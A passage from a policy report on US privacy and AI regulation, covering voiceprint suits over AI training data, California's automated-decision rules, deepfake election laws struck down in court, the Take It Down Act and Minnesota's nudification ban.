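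Meta's objection has some force. Software that recognises speakers is widely available, so on a loose reading almost any company that stores recordings could make voiceprints from them. The evidence about accounts is also ambiguous, because Meta may identify the speaker from the logged-in account without needing the voice. Illston declined to say exactly when a recording becomes a voiceprint.

But a test of actual use would be difficult to enforce. Only Meta knows what it does with its recordings, and BIPA requires consent before collection, when there is no use to observe. A test of capability lets plaintiffs ask what the company's technology can do. In January 2025 Judge Illston had ordered Meta to answer questions about technology it had not set up for Illinois users.

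The capability test also keeps the law current without an amendment. A recording that no computer could match to a speaker in 2008 may be easy to match now. The drawback is that a company could come to hold biometric data without changing its practices, because its software improved.

### Faces and voices used to train AI

Training a model on recordings slightly adjusts its internal numbers with each example. The finished model may contain no separate record of any one speaker, although researchers have sometimes reconstructed a person's face from a trained face-recognition model. BIPA clearly applies if the developer computes a voiceprint or face template in the process. If the developer computes neither, plaintiffs have to argue that the model itself contains biometric data or that the developer profits from such data through the model.

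Early suits over training data produced conflicting rulings. Microsoft and Amazon had obtained Diversity in Faces, a set of face data that IBM released. People in the pictures sued both companies, partly under BIPA's ban on profiting from biometric data. A federal judge in Washington state dismissed that claim against Microsoft because the plaintiffs had not shown that its products gave anyone access to their data. The same judge let the claim proceed against Amazon on the theory that the data had become part of the product. Yew and Xiang think the two companies probably used the data in much the same way. They argue that courts should also consider how a company acquired its training data, because the intrusion happens when the data is acquired.

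In May 2026 journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators filed nine class actions in Chicago accusing Google, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and others of using their voices to train AI, according to Capitol News Illinois. Loevy's *Meta BIPA Complaint* (2026) alleges that Meta extracted voiceprints to build speech models such as Voicebox. It also lists the company's earlier biometric settlements, including $68.5 million over Instagram, presumably to show that any violation was reckless and subject to damages of $5,000 per person. In October users sued over the Grok chatbot, which edits photographs they upload.

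In a similar case over facial data, Meta argues that the plaintiffs cannot prove it used their photographs, and that BIPA does not apply to it because it owns a financial services subsidiary, according to Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims*. BIPA exempts financial institutions that are subject to a federal privacy law, and their affiliates. If the second argument succeeds, this old exemption could cover all the activities of a technology company that has a payments business.

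The exemption already covers companies other than banks. On 28 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit agreed that it protects Nuance, which supplied voice identification to a financial adviser, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Cisneros v. Nuance Communications, Inc* (2026). That fits poorly with the act's history, since Pay By Touch, the company that prompted the act, also verified customers' identities for payments.

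A settlement may not quickly end a dispute over new technology. In July 2026, six years after the first suits against Clearview, the Seventh Circuit set aside the approval of a settlement that gave the class a stake in the company. The court found problems with the process but, according to the Illinois State Bar Association, did not object in principle to the stake or to the lack of new limits on Clearview's conduct.

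Texas amended its biometric law to exempt AI development. The exemption gives companies a clear answer on training data, but in most cases the attorney general can no longer use the law against a developer that trains on people's faces without consent.

### California's regulations on automated decisions

Proposition 24 required CalPrivacy to write rules on cybersecurity audits, privacy risk assessments, and software that makes decisions about people. The agency first had to hire staff, and it began work on these rules in early 2023. Its board approved them unanimously on 24 July 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *CPPA Board Approves New Rules on Automated Decisionmaking Technology* (2025). The state office that reviews regulations approved them that September.

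| Duty | Date | Time since the ballot measure |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the risks of a new activity before starting it | January 2026 | 5 years, 2 months |
| Follow the rules on automated decisions | January 2027 | 6 years, 2 months |
| Finish assessing activities that began before 2026 | December 2027 | 7 years, 1 month |
| Send the agency a summary of risk assessments; first audits due from companies with revenue over $100 million | April 2028 | 7 years, 5 months |
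| First audits due from companies with revenue under $50 million | April 2030 | 9 years, 5 months |

The dates come from the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025) and from Paul Weiss (2026), which explains the separate deadlines for old and new activities. The delay harmed Californians most in automated decisions. Between the vote and January 2027, chatbots and other AI products went from novelties to everyday tools.

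The agency also narrowed the rules before they took effect. Business groups, legislators and Governor Gavin Newsom objected that the drafts would be expensive and would intrude on the legislature's authority. In spring 2025 the agency removed targeted advertising based on a company's own data from the drafts, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). It also removed every mention of artificial intelligence, so training certain AI systems would no longer trigger a risk assessment. Board members wanted to leave room for the legislature to write a general AI law, IAPP reports.

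Other cuts affected the monitoring of employees, students and public places. The agency's chair, Jennifer Urban, described the rules on automated decisions as "cut to the bone", according to Privacy World (2025). The Los Angeles public broadcaster LAist reported staff estimates that the changes reduced companies' first-year costs from $834 million to $143 million and that 90% of the businesses originally covered would no longer have to comply. These estimates don't include what people lose when a faulty program turns them down for a job or a flat.

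The final rules cover technology that uses personal data and computation to "replace human decision making or substantially replace human decision making" (quoted in Lowenstein Sandler, 2025). They cover an employer whose software rejects job applicants by itself, but probably not one whose recruiter reads the software's ranking, studies the applications and makes a real choice. The definition should still apply as technology changes because it doesn't name a specific technology, but it gives companies a reason to add a human reviewer who rarely disagrees with the software.

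An agency can correct its mistakes without waiting for a lawsuit or a new statute. IAPP reports that Alastair Mactaggart, who backed the 2018 privacy initiative and later joined the agency's board, told colleagues at the final vote that "nothing is written in stone". But the lobbying that narrowed the rules could also block an attempt to widen them.

### Suing under older laws

Californians cannot bring a claim like Delgado's, because the CCPA does not let them sue over the collection of their voice data. One Messenger user instead sued Meta under an anti-hacking law, accusing it of taking his voiceprint. A federal judge dismissed the case in September 2026, finding that the user had authorised the use of his voice data (Kimery, 2026, *Meta defeats California voiceprint suit as judge finds data use authorized*).

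Plaintiffs have had more success with California's wiretap law, the Invasion of Privacy Act of 1967. It forbids anyone to tap a telephone or telegraph line, or to read a message in transit, without the consent of everyone in the conversation. A victim can sue for $5,000 per violation without proving any loss. Lawyers now file hundreds of suits a year applying these rules to websites.

The argument is that an outside company is listening in if its code copies a visitor's chat messages as they travel to a website, because the visitor agreed to talk only to the website. In one case, patients alleged that the Meta Pixel, a piece of tracking code, let Meta intercept their medical information and messages, according to the *Order on Motion to Dismiss* from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. In August 2025 a San Francisco jury found that Meta had broken the 1967 act by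 collecting what users entered into the period-tracking app Flo.

Companies reply that a supplier of chat or tracking software is only a tool of the website, like a tape recorder that one party to a call has bought. Whether courts accept this argument matters for AI customer service. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), callers to several businesses sued Google, alleging that its AI had listened to their calls, transcribed them and suggested replies to the staff. A federal judge let the case continue because Google allegedly could use the calls to improve its own AI models, whether or not it did. This is close to the test Illston applied to Meta's voice recordings.

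The wiretap suits also undercut the choices California made in the CCPA. The wiretap act requires consent in advance and lets the people affected sue, so a website could follow the CCPA carefully and still face a wiretap claim. If such a site had 10,000 Californian visitors and committed one violation against each, it could owe $50 million, more than the roughly $31.6 million the two public enforcers have obtained in all their CCPA cases.

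The California Senate unanimously passed SB 690 in June 2025, which would exempt data collection for a commercial business purpose from the state's wiretap act. The Assembly did not vote on the bill that year. In October 2025, federal judge Vince Chhabria complained that the act's wording was a mess when applied to the internet and urged legislators to rewrite it.

Plaintiffs similarly use a federal law, the Video Privacy Protection Act, to sue websites and apps that show videos and share viewers' data. Congress passed the law in 1988 after a newspaper published a list of the films a Supreme Court nominee had rented. These suits often fail for lack of proof. On 25 November 2026, a federal appeals court ruled for Hearst Television, whose app had sent user data to Google and another company. In *First Circuit Affirms Summary Judgment For Media Company In VPPA Class Action*, Maatman, Donoho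 and Ryan read the decision as a warning to plaintiffs who rely on general expert theories.

People can therefore still bring privacy suits under older laws when a new privacy law does not allow private suits. Judges may then have to apply rules that legislators wrote for older technology and award damages they set for other problems. A legislature that wants only public enforcement has to amend the older laws as well.

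### Broad and precise wording

A broadly worded law can last a very long time if applying it doesn't depend on a particular technology. A New York law of 1903 forbids the commercial use of a person's identity without written consent. In 2025 a federal judge applied it to an AI company that had sold copies of two actors' voices. According to Privacy World, the judge reasoned that the law protects a person's identity and asked whether people would recognise the actors.

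Precise wording gives companies more certainty, but new technology is more likely to fall outside it. Texas's 2019 election law covers fake video, so it does not cover a cloned voice in a telephone call. New York City's biometric law forbids businesses to profit from a "transaction" of biometric data, and in December 2025 a federal judge dismissed a claim under it because the defendant had allegedly used such data but not sold it.

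The uncertainty created by broad wording matters more when it is harder to comply as a precaution. An employer unsure whether its time clock collects fingerprints or something slightly different can give workers a consent form anyway. An AI developer cannot easily get written releases from everyone whose voice appears in its training data, so it has to leave the recordings out, pay for licensed ones, or risk violating the law. A broad definition may therefore determine whether the developer can build its product.

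Legislators can make a law easier to apply to newer technology by defining what it covers according to function and letting an agency publish examples. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) defines "biometric information" by its use in identifying someone, but the state gave no agency the power to explain the definition. A company with a new product has to guess whether the law covers it, and a court may take years to decide.

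## Deepfake laws in court and in Congress

The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech, and vague wording can help persuade a judge to strike down a law that does so. The amendment has been an obstacle to laws against election deepfakes several times since 2024. Sexual deepfakes use the same technology, but 46 states had laws against them by January 2026, and Congress has also legislated against them.

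### California's two election laws

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts political videos as "Mr Reagan", published a mock campaign advertisement for Vice President Kamala Harris in which an AI copy of her voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labelled the video as parody, but Elon Musk shared it on X without saying it was parody. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, condemned the video and on 17 September signed two election laws, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta*. The institute's lawyers, who represent Kohls, sued minutes later.

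The first law, AB 2839, banned "materially deceptive" media about candidates, election officials and voting equipment. It covered digitally made or altered media that a reasonable person would take for a genuine record and that was "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's reputation or chances, or to undermine confidence in the result. The ban applied for the 120 days before an election, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024). Satirists, and candidates who posted fakes of themselves, were exempt if they added a disclaimer.

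AB 2839 also widened the right to sue, which California's 2019 election law had given to the candidate depicted. Under AB 2839, anyone who received the deceptive media could sue for damages and lawyers' fees, even if the defendant had only republished it.

The second law, AB 2655, required large platforms such as X and YouTube to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to an election, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) describes. Regulating platforms appeals to enforcers because a state can find a dozen platforms much more easily than thousands of anonymous posters.

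### Why AB 2839 failed

Federal judge John Mendez blocked AB 2839 on 2 October 2024, fifteen days after it took effect. He explained his final decision in *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025).

Mendez first considered whether the law restricted speech because of its content. The law applied only to certain subjects, punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not those that flattered one, and treated candidates and broadcasters more leniently than other speakers. A law of that kind must pass strict scrutiny, the hardest test in American free-speech law. The state must prove that it has a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would serve it.

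California had a compelling interest. Its legislators had cited robocalls that went out before the 2024 New Hampshire primary, in which a voice that sounded like President Biden's urged people not to vote. Mendez accepted that political deepfakes put elections at risk.

The state lost because it could not show that it had chosen the least restrictive remedy. People whose reputations suffer from a fake can already sue for defamation, and sometimes for invasion of privacy or copyright infringement. Mendez also suggested that California could have narrowed the law to cover only false statements about when, where and how to vote, or only speech that actually intimidated voters, or could have allowed only candidates who were harmed to sue.

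His other alternative was counter-speech, which means answering a falsehood instead of suppressing it. California's expert said political deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too quickly for governments to counteract. The plaintiffs' expert pointed to two fact-checking tools already in wide use, X's chatbot Grok and Community Notes, which lets X's users attach corrections to posts.

A tool can be widely used without correcting false beliefs before election day, and a note on X doesn't help someone who hears a fake voice on the phone. But California had the burden of showing that the alternatives would fail, and Mendez found that the state had imposed a ban without exploring them.

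California also argued that satirists had little to fear because they only had to add a label. The law required lettering so large that the label would have filled the screen in many videos, and Mendez wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke". The state offered to give up the size requirement, but Mendez replied that the remaining rule would require labels on parody and not on media made purely to deceive. That objection holds only if the ban is struck down, since AB 2839 prohibited the deceptive media outright. His ruling did not concern a separate California law that requires candidates and political committees to disclose AI in their advertisements.

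Mendez called the right to sue the most significant way AB 2839 went beyond older limits on speech. Defamation law lets only the injured person sue. If almost anyone can sue, political opponents can use lawsuits to harass a speaker, and the cost of a defence may silence people whose posts are legal. Illinois's BIPA lets people sue if a company took their own fingerprints, but AB 2839 was struck down partly because it let people sue over a video they had merely seen.

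The judge also found the wording too vague. A fake video of a candidate promising amnesty to undocumented immigrants might lose the candidate votes among some viewers and win votes among others, so nobody can say in advance whether it is likely to harm the candidate's chances. At the hearing, the state's lawyer took no position on whether the Harris video was illegal.

The final order protects only three plaintiffs from California's enforcement of AB 2839: Kohls, the satirical website The Babylon Bee and Kelly Chang Rickert. The state could in theory use the law against someone else, but that person could cite a ruling that the entire law is unconstitutional.

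### How Section 230 defeated AB 2655

Mendez struck down the platform law, AB 2655, on 5 August 2025 for a different reason. Section 230, a 1996 federal provision, shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post and overrides state laws that conflict with it. AB 2655 would have held platforms responsible for leaving up other people's videos. Because that conflict was enough to strike down the law, Mendez did not decide whether the law also violated free speech, according to The Washington Stand's *Federal Judge Strikes Down California’s Deepfake Law* (2025).

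The legal ground on which a court strikes down a deepfake law affects what legislators can do next. A state cannot avoid Section 230 by redrafting a law that still requires platforms to police users' posts. Section 230 is a federal statute, so Congress can override it with a later law. Neither Congress nor a state can override the First Amendment with an ordinary law.

California has appealed both rulings to the Ninth Circuit, according to *As deepfakes proliferate, legal protections struggle to keep pace*, by the law firm Haynes Boone. The state filed its opening brief in January 2026, and the plaintiffs answered on 11 March. They defend the Section 230 ruling and argue in the alternative that AB 2655 violates the First Amendment. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute lists no decision.

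### Minnesota's election law

Minnesota's election deepfake law remains in force, and no court has decided whether it is constitutional. The 2023 law made it a crime for a person to spread a deepfake within 90 days of an election if they know or should know that it is fake, lack the depicted person's consent, and intend to injure a candidate or influence the result. A 2024 amendment extended the period and required candidates who break the law to give up their nomination or office. The law has no exception for parody.

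Kohls challenged this law too, with Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator. In February 2026 the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, refused to block it. The law covers only fakes so realistic that a reasonable person would believe them. Kohls labels his videos as parody, so the court held that the law did not apply to him and that he had no standing. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) reproduces most of the opinion.

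Franson did have standing, because she had shared Musk's unlabelled post of the Harris video. But she had waited 16 months to sue over a law she had voted for, and the judges would not grant an emergency order after such a delay.

The two courts therefore treated similar labels very differently. The Eighth Circuit assumed that a parody label prevents deception, whereas Mendez found that ordinary people had mistaken the plaintiffs' satire for real. Minnesota's reading protects careful satirists but also makes it harder for them to challenge the law in court. A video can easily lose its label when someone else reposts it, as the Harris video did.

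Jeff Hancock, an expert for Minnesota, argued in a declaration that free speech alone could not counteract deepfakes, but he cited a journal article that ChatGPT had made up. The trial judge, Laura Provinzino, excluded the declaration, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024). The case is now on hold for possible coordination with a separate suit by X.

X argued that Section 230 overrides the Minnesota law. Provinzino dismissed that claim in December 2025, reportedly for lack of standing, and left the free-speech claim open (MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*). In September 2026 the state asked her to dismiss X's amended complaint. According to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*, the state argued that X still had not shown a credible threat of prosecution.

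### Hawaii and Montana

Hawaii's Act 191, which resembled California's law, banned deceptive media that risked harming a candidate's prospects or changing voting behaviour. Judge Shanlyn Park struck it down in January 2026 because it discriminated by content and speaker, as The Washington Times (2026) reported.

Montana passed a milder law in 2025. It covers the 60 days before voting begins, according to the Montana Code Annotated's *Use of deepfakes in election communications and electioneering communications* (2025). The sponsor, state senator Janet Ellis, said it "just requires disclosure" and does not prohibit anyone from publishing a deepfake, according to KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court*.

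Dan Bartel, a former Republican legislator, brought the test case. His political committee had mailed AI-altered pictures of candidates holding pride flags and wearing pronoun badges, and one of a candidate pumping ten-dollar bills out of a petrol pump. The candidates and their allies filed complaints, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* (2026). Nobody would mistake the petrol pump picture for a real photograph. The flag pictures are a closer case, because they were made from real photographs of the candidates and a voter could believe them.

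On 16 September 2026 Judge Susan Watters barred Montana from enforcing its deepfake law against Bartel and the committee during that year's election. MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) says the law requires disclaimers on negative advertisements. If so, it has a fault that Mendez found in California's law, since a flattering fake would need no disclaimer. Courts can evidently block a disclosure rule even when it stops short of a ban.

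| Law | Latest result | Did a court rule on free speech? |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 | Struck down August 2025; on appeal | Yes |
| California AB 2655 | Struck down August 2025 under Section 230; on appeal | No |
| Hawaii Act 191 | Struck down January 2026 | Yes |
| Minnesota election law | In force; two suits pending | No |
| Montana election law | Blocked September 2026 for one man and his committee | Only a preliminary ruling |

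These are only a few of the 28 states with election deepfake laws. Opponents probably chose broad laws to challenge first, so narrower ones may do better in court.

### How often states have enforced the election laws

These cases involved hardly any enforcement. California's ban lasted fifteen days before Mendez blocked it. More than three years after passing its law, Minnesota was arguing that X faced no credible threat of prosecution. Montana's campaign regulator concluded that Bartel's mailers were satire and said he would dismiss all three complaints, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026). There seems to be no national count of prosecutions, so prosecutors elsewhere may have brought cases that attracted little notice.

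Enforcers have little time to act on a deepfake posted shortly before an election. Someone has to report it, and an official has to find out who made it and decide whether a reasonable viewer would believe it. A penalty imposed six months later doesn't help the voters who were misled. Anonymous or foreign posters can also expect never to pay one.

A law can still deter people even if no one is penalized. According to *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* (Lutey, 2026), Watters found that Bartel had good reason to fear enforcement because of the complaints and the commissioner's actions during the primary. Local campaigns that sign their mailers are easy to find and have reason to be cautious. The laws may therefore deter identifiable critics more than the anonymous deceivers legislators had in mind.

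### Unlabelled videos in the 2026 midterms

Political campaigns used AI heavily before the elections of 3 November 2026. By 11 October the Wesleyan Media Project, which studies political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI. Fortune reported in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) that more than 70% of them did not disclose the use of AI.

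The 70% figure does not measure lawbreaking. Campaigns' uses of AI ranged from replacing stock footage to fabricating a monologue by a Texas Senate candidate. Most deepfake laws concern false depictions of real people, so an AI picture of a factory or an empty street usually needs no label. In January 2026, 22 states had no election deepfake law. Shapanka's *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms* found no federal rules to fill the gap and no consensus among the states.

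Whether a video breaks the law also depends on when it ran. Texas's 30-day period began on 4 October, a week before the researchers' cut-off date, and a 60-day period began on 4 September. A video from July could be deceptive and unlabelled without breaking either kind of law. A labelled video could still be illegal in Texas, where the law has no exception for labelled fakes. To estimate a rate of violations, researchers would have to check each video against the state law that applied where and when it ran.

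### From state laws to the Take It Down Act

Sexual deepfakes are far more common than political ones. *Deepfake Liability* (Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky, 2026) puts pornography at 98% of all deepfake videos online. That figure probably comes from a 2023 count and may have changed since, as cheap video tools have made other kinds of deepfake more common.

State laws against sexual deepfakes left two gaps. Some, like Virginia's, require proof of malice, so they may not cover someone who shared an image for amusement. Section 230 also made it difficult for states to get platforms to remove images.

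Congress addressed both gaps in the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025 after the House passed it by 409 votes to 2. The act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without consent, whether the image is real or a "digital forgery". If the person is an adult, prosecutors must show that the publisher intended harm or that the publication caused it, and the image must not be a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child. Threatening to publish such an image is also a crime.

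The criminal provisions applied at once, but platforms had a year to prepare for the removal duty, which has been in force since 19 May 2026. It works as follows:

1. The person depicted, or a representative, sends the platform a signed request that identifies the image and states in good faith that its publication was not consensual.
2. The platform must remove the image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies that it knows about.
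3. If it does not, the Federal Trade Commission can treat the failure as an unfair or deceptive business practice and seek a civil penalty of more than $50,000 per violation.

California's AB 2655 similarly required platforms to remove content after a user's report, but Section 230 preempted it. The federal duty avoids that problem because one act of Congress can override another, but it must still satisfy the First Amendment.

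A victim can easily check whether a platform has met its duty by looking for the image after two days. But the act does not let the victim sue the platform. The victim can only complain to the commission, which brings few privacy cases. Californians can likewise only complain when a website ignores their opt-out.

Six months is too short to judge the removal duty. A platform's count of removed images would also be a poor measure of success, because it would not separate images shared without consent from lawful ones or show how many reappeared on other sites.

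A separate proposal, the DEFIANCE Act, would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who made or shared them for damages, capped at $150,000 in most cases. The Senate passed it in January 2026, but it has not become law. For now, whether a victim can sue depends largely on the state.

### Nudify services and Grok

A nudify service turns a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic nude image. Most state laws punish whoever makes or shares the image, and that person may be a schoolmate or someone the victim can't identify. Enforcers have therefore begun to pursue the services. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 popular nudify websites under California's general law on unfair business practices. Several of the sites later went offline.

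Around the turn of 2026 the problem spread from obscure websites to a major platform. X released an image-editing feature based on Grok, made by Musk's company xAI, and users began asking it to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group that has clashed with Musk, estimated that Grok produced three million sexualised images, including 23,000 of children (All Rise News). The estimate covers 11 days, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026), which works out at about 190 images a minute. "Sexualised" is a broader category than nude, so many of the images would probably fall outside the laws on intimate images.

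In January 2026 California's attorney general sent xAI a letter demanding that it stop, and the company restricted the feature. Minnesota went further and banned nudification technology. Legislators approved the ban by 197 votes to 1, and it took effect on 1 August. The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 each time a company lets someone use its service to nudify a picture of an identifiable person.

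The law imposes strict liability, so a company is liable even if it didn't know about the misuse or tried to prevent it. If Minnesotans made 100,000 attempts to nudify someone with a general image tool, and its filter stopped 99.9% of them, the 100 pictures that got through could cost the company $50 million. Under strict liability, the state doesn't have to prove what a company knew, and the company has a reason to keep improving its filter. But companies may also block lawful pictures or withdraw their tools from the state.

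xAI sued on 27 July, calling the law "clumsy" and saying that it already polices its users, according to MPR News (2026). Its complaint describes an innocent use of Grok's image tool, in which kindergarten teachers make dinosaur colouring pages. The state mocked that example in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion* (2026).

On 4 September Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law, even though the US Justice Department had sided with xAI, according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026). Frank wrote that xAI did not dispute the harm that nudified images cause. Like Franson, the company had also hurt its case by waiting. It sued nearly three months after the law's enactment and five days before the law took effect, which suggested to the judge that the company did not fear irreparable harm.

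The ruling leaves the constitutional question open, and the Eighth Circuit is now reviewing the case. In *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment*, the legal scholar Kosseff (2026) thinks the case may settle what an AI company must know before a state can hold it liable.

### Why the two kinds of law fared differently

Legislators like both kinds of law. The difference between them has appeared mostly in court and follows from the tests Mendez applied to AB 2839.

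A sexual deepfake has an identifiable victim, and a court can ask whether that person consented. Consent may be hard to prove, but it doesn't depend on anyone's politics. An election deepfake supposedly harms voters as a whole, so legislators had to define the harm through predictions about reputations, electoral prospects and public confidence. Mendez found that wording too vague. Moderators can also usually tell at a glance whether a picture shows a naked person, but they have to know the facts of a campaign to tell whether a video misrepresents a candidate.

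Counter-speech is a plausible remedy for a lie about a candidate, since a voter who learns that a video is fake can disregard it. But counter-speech and labels do very little for the victim of a sexual deepfake. A state defending a law against sexual deepfakes therefore has a much better answer when a judge asks about less restrictive alternatives.

The laws also differ in the value of the speech they restrict. American courts give political speech their strongest protection, and satirists have long made up quotes for politicians. Few people would argue that a fake nude of a classmate contributes to public debate. Kosseff told MPR News (2026) that Minnesota probably has a stronger case for its nudification ban than California had for its election law, partly for this reason.

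State supreme courts in Illinois, Vermont and Minnesota had already upheld laws against sharing real intimate images without consent. These precedents help defenders of deepfake laws, but they rest partly on privacy, and a fake reveals nothing private about the person's body. So defenders have to rely more on the victim's humiliation and the misuse of their identity.

Minnesota's nudification ban lacks some of these advantages because it regulates a tool instead of publishing a particular image. Law professor James Grimmelmann noted in Indicator's *Musk sues Minnesota over synthetic nudes law* that the ban's definitions cover services that could make consensual nudes or images with scientific or political value. He thought the state could plausibly argue that only a broad ban would prevent misuse, but later said xAI seemed to have strong arguments. The American Civil Liberties Union's Minnesota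 branch and the free-speech group FIRE have also raised concerns. Unlike the federal act, the ban has no exception for matters of public concern, so it could apply to a crude political cartoon if it were realistic enough.

### False complaints

Critics of the Take It Down Act mostly accept that platforms should remove nonconsensual sexual images, but they object that a 48-hour deadline invites false complaints. An angry former partner could report a picture that an adult performer published willingly, or a politician could report an embarrassing but lawful one. The platform can't tell from a sexual picture whether the person in it consented.

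Platforms have an incentive to remove posts that draw complaints. Suppose leaving a post up is worth $1 to the platform, the penalty for ignoring a valid request is $50,000, and the commission would pursue one in 1,000 such cases. The expected penalty for ignoring a valid request is then $50, so the platform saves money by removing any image whose complaint has more than a 2% chance of being valid. The act also protects a platform that removes a lawful image in good faith. Even the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which has campaigned for years for laws against image abuse, criticised the removal provision as open to misuse.

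Supporters reply that leaving a fake nude up does more damage than wrongly removing a lawful picture. A platform can restore the lawful picture after a few days, but people may copy a fake nude thousands of times in that period, and no later order can retrieve the copies. The person depicted, or someone acting for them, must also sign the removal request, which should discourage casual abuse.

This reply justifies fast removal better than it justifies the Take It Down Act's lack of safeguards. US copyright law also relies on removal requests, but unlike the act, it lets the person who posted the material contest a removal and makes people liable for knowingly false claims. Congress could add both safeguards without extending the 48-hour deadline, although a right to contest would need some protection against abusers who use it to put the images back.

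## The effect on other states and on federal policy

Congress passed the Take It Down Act about six years after the first state law on sexual deepfakes. It has debated a general privacy law for nearly 20 years without passing one, according to Morgan Lewis' *State AGs Take the Lead on Privacy Enforcement as Federal Action Stalls* (2025). States have passed their own laws instead, mostly by copying one another.

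Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, counts 24 states with comprehensive privacy laws, which cover most kinds of personal data. CodaMail's *US State Privacy Laws* explains that other counts are lower because they leave out Florida, whose law applies only to companies with more than $1 billion in revenue. That is probably why Mayer Brown's *Vermont Enacts Comprehensive Consumer Privacy Law* (2026) calls Vermont the 24th state and Future of Privacy Forum's *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts* calls it the 23rd.

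The laws spread slowly at first. California passed its law in 2018, and two states followed in 2021, two in 2022 and 15 over the next two years, according to Constangy's *Back to the future*. No state passed one in 2025, but Oklahoma, Alabama, Louisiana and Vermont did in 2026.

Each state's attorney general can enforce its law, and in nearly all of the 24 states nobody else can. In Colorado, district attorneys can also enforce the law. In California, the state privacy agency, CalPrivacy, can too, and people can sue over some data breaches.

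### How Virginia's law became the model

Virginia passed its Consumer Data Protection Act in March 2021. A company needs consent to use sensitive data but can use other data until the person objects. It must also assess the risks of certain activities. Only the attorney general can sue, and must first give the company 30 days to fix the problem. CodaMail estimates that at least 15 states have adopted this template. No other state had passed a law in California's style by July 2025, according to Morgan Lewis.

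The template began in Washington State, and the Future of Privacy Forum still calls it the Washington Privacy Act framework, but Washington never passed the bill. Andrew Kingman, who lobbies on privacy bills for industry, said the state's comprehensive bills failed several times because the House tried to add a private right of action, according to Privacy Daily's *State Officials and Privacy Lobbyist Debate Private Right of Action*. Virginia's legislators left out private suits and passed their bill in a single short session. Reuters reported in 2021 that Amazon had drafted the Virginia bill.

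Colorado, Connecticut and Utah all passed similar laws before Virginia's took effect in January 2023. When they copied its enforcement clause, nobody had yet used it. They likely chose it because a bill containing it could pass. James Maroney, the state senator behind Connecticut's law, said at the same event that he "could not have passed a bill" there with a private right of action. He thought getting a law enacted mattered more than getting it perfect.

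Other states have been more willing to copy California's privacy requirements than its way of enforcing them. None has created a privacy agency like CalPrivacy, but many now make companies honour browser signals such as Global Privacy Control. In May 2026, Connecticut passed a law that, much like California's, lets people ask all data brokers to delete their data with a single request. Brokers must start processing these requests in October 2028. People-search companies sued in September 2026, arguing that requiring them to delete information taken from public records violates the First Amendment.

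Some states have begun to drop the cure period from their privacy laws. By CodaMail's count, five states have let theirs expire and two never had one, while Indiana, Kentucky and Nebraska have made theirs permanent. States are also coordinating privacy enforcement through a group that now has twelve regulators, according to Law360's *State Privacy Enforcer Consortium Adds Vermont To Ranks*. Vermont's attorney general joined more than a year before that state's privacy law takes effect.

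Texas shows that a state can enforce the Virginia template vigorously. In January 2025 it sued the insurer Allstate and a subsidiary for allegedly using the precise locations of more than 45 million people without consent. Maroney said that people see the Texas law as weak but the state has put a lot of money into enforcing it. Most of the other 23 states have smaller budgets.

### Illinois as a warning

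The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the Chamber of Progress have used lawsuits under BIPA to argue against allowing private suits elsewhere. No other state has adopted BIPA's combination of written consent, private suits and fixed damages for biometric data. When Colorado added consent rules for biometric data to its privacy law in 2024, it left enforcement to public officials.

BIPA may not have made much difference, because opponents of private suits have plenty of other examples. Kingman said a New Jersey law protecting the home addresses of judges and police officers had led to class actions worth hundreds of millions of dollars. He also said lawyers filed 50 class actions in the CCPA's first six months, looking for a way around its limits.

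Maroney's objection fits Illinois better. He said the real problem with private suits is that companies can wait years for courts to explain the rules. BIPA took effect in 2008, and Illinois courts still have not settled how much some employers owe for scans made before the 2024 amendment. Illinois's fixed damages made that uncertainty expensive, but a legislature can allow private suits without fixed damages, as Washington and Vermont both tried to do.

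### Washington's health data law

Washington legislators passed the My Health My Data Act in April 2023, less than a year after the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion. They feared that prosecutors or private groups in other states might use data from period-tracking apps, searches or phone locations to identify people who had sought an abortion. The act requires companies to get consent before they collect or share more health data than a requested service needs, and signed authorisation before they sell any. It also bans companies from using geofences (virtual boundaries that detect phones) around clinics to track or target visitors.

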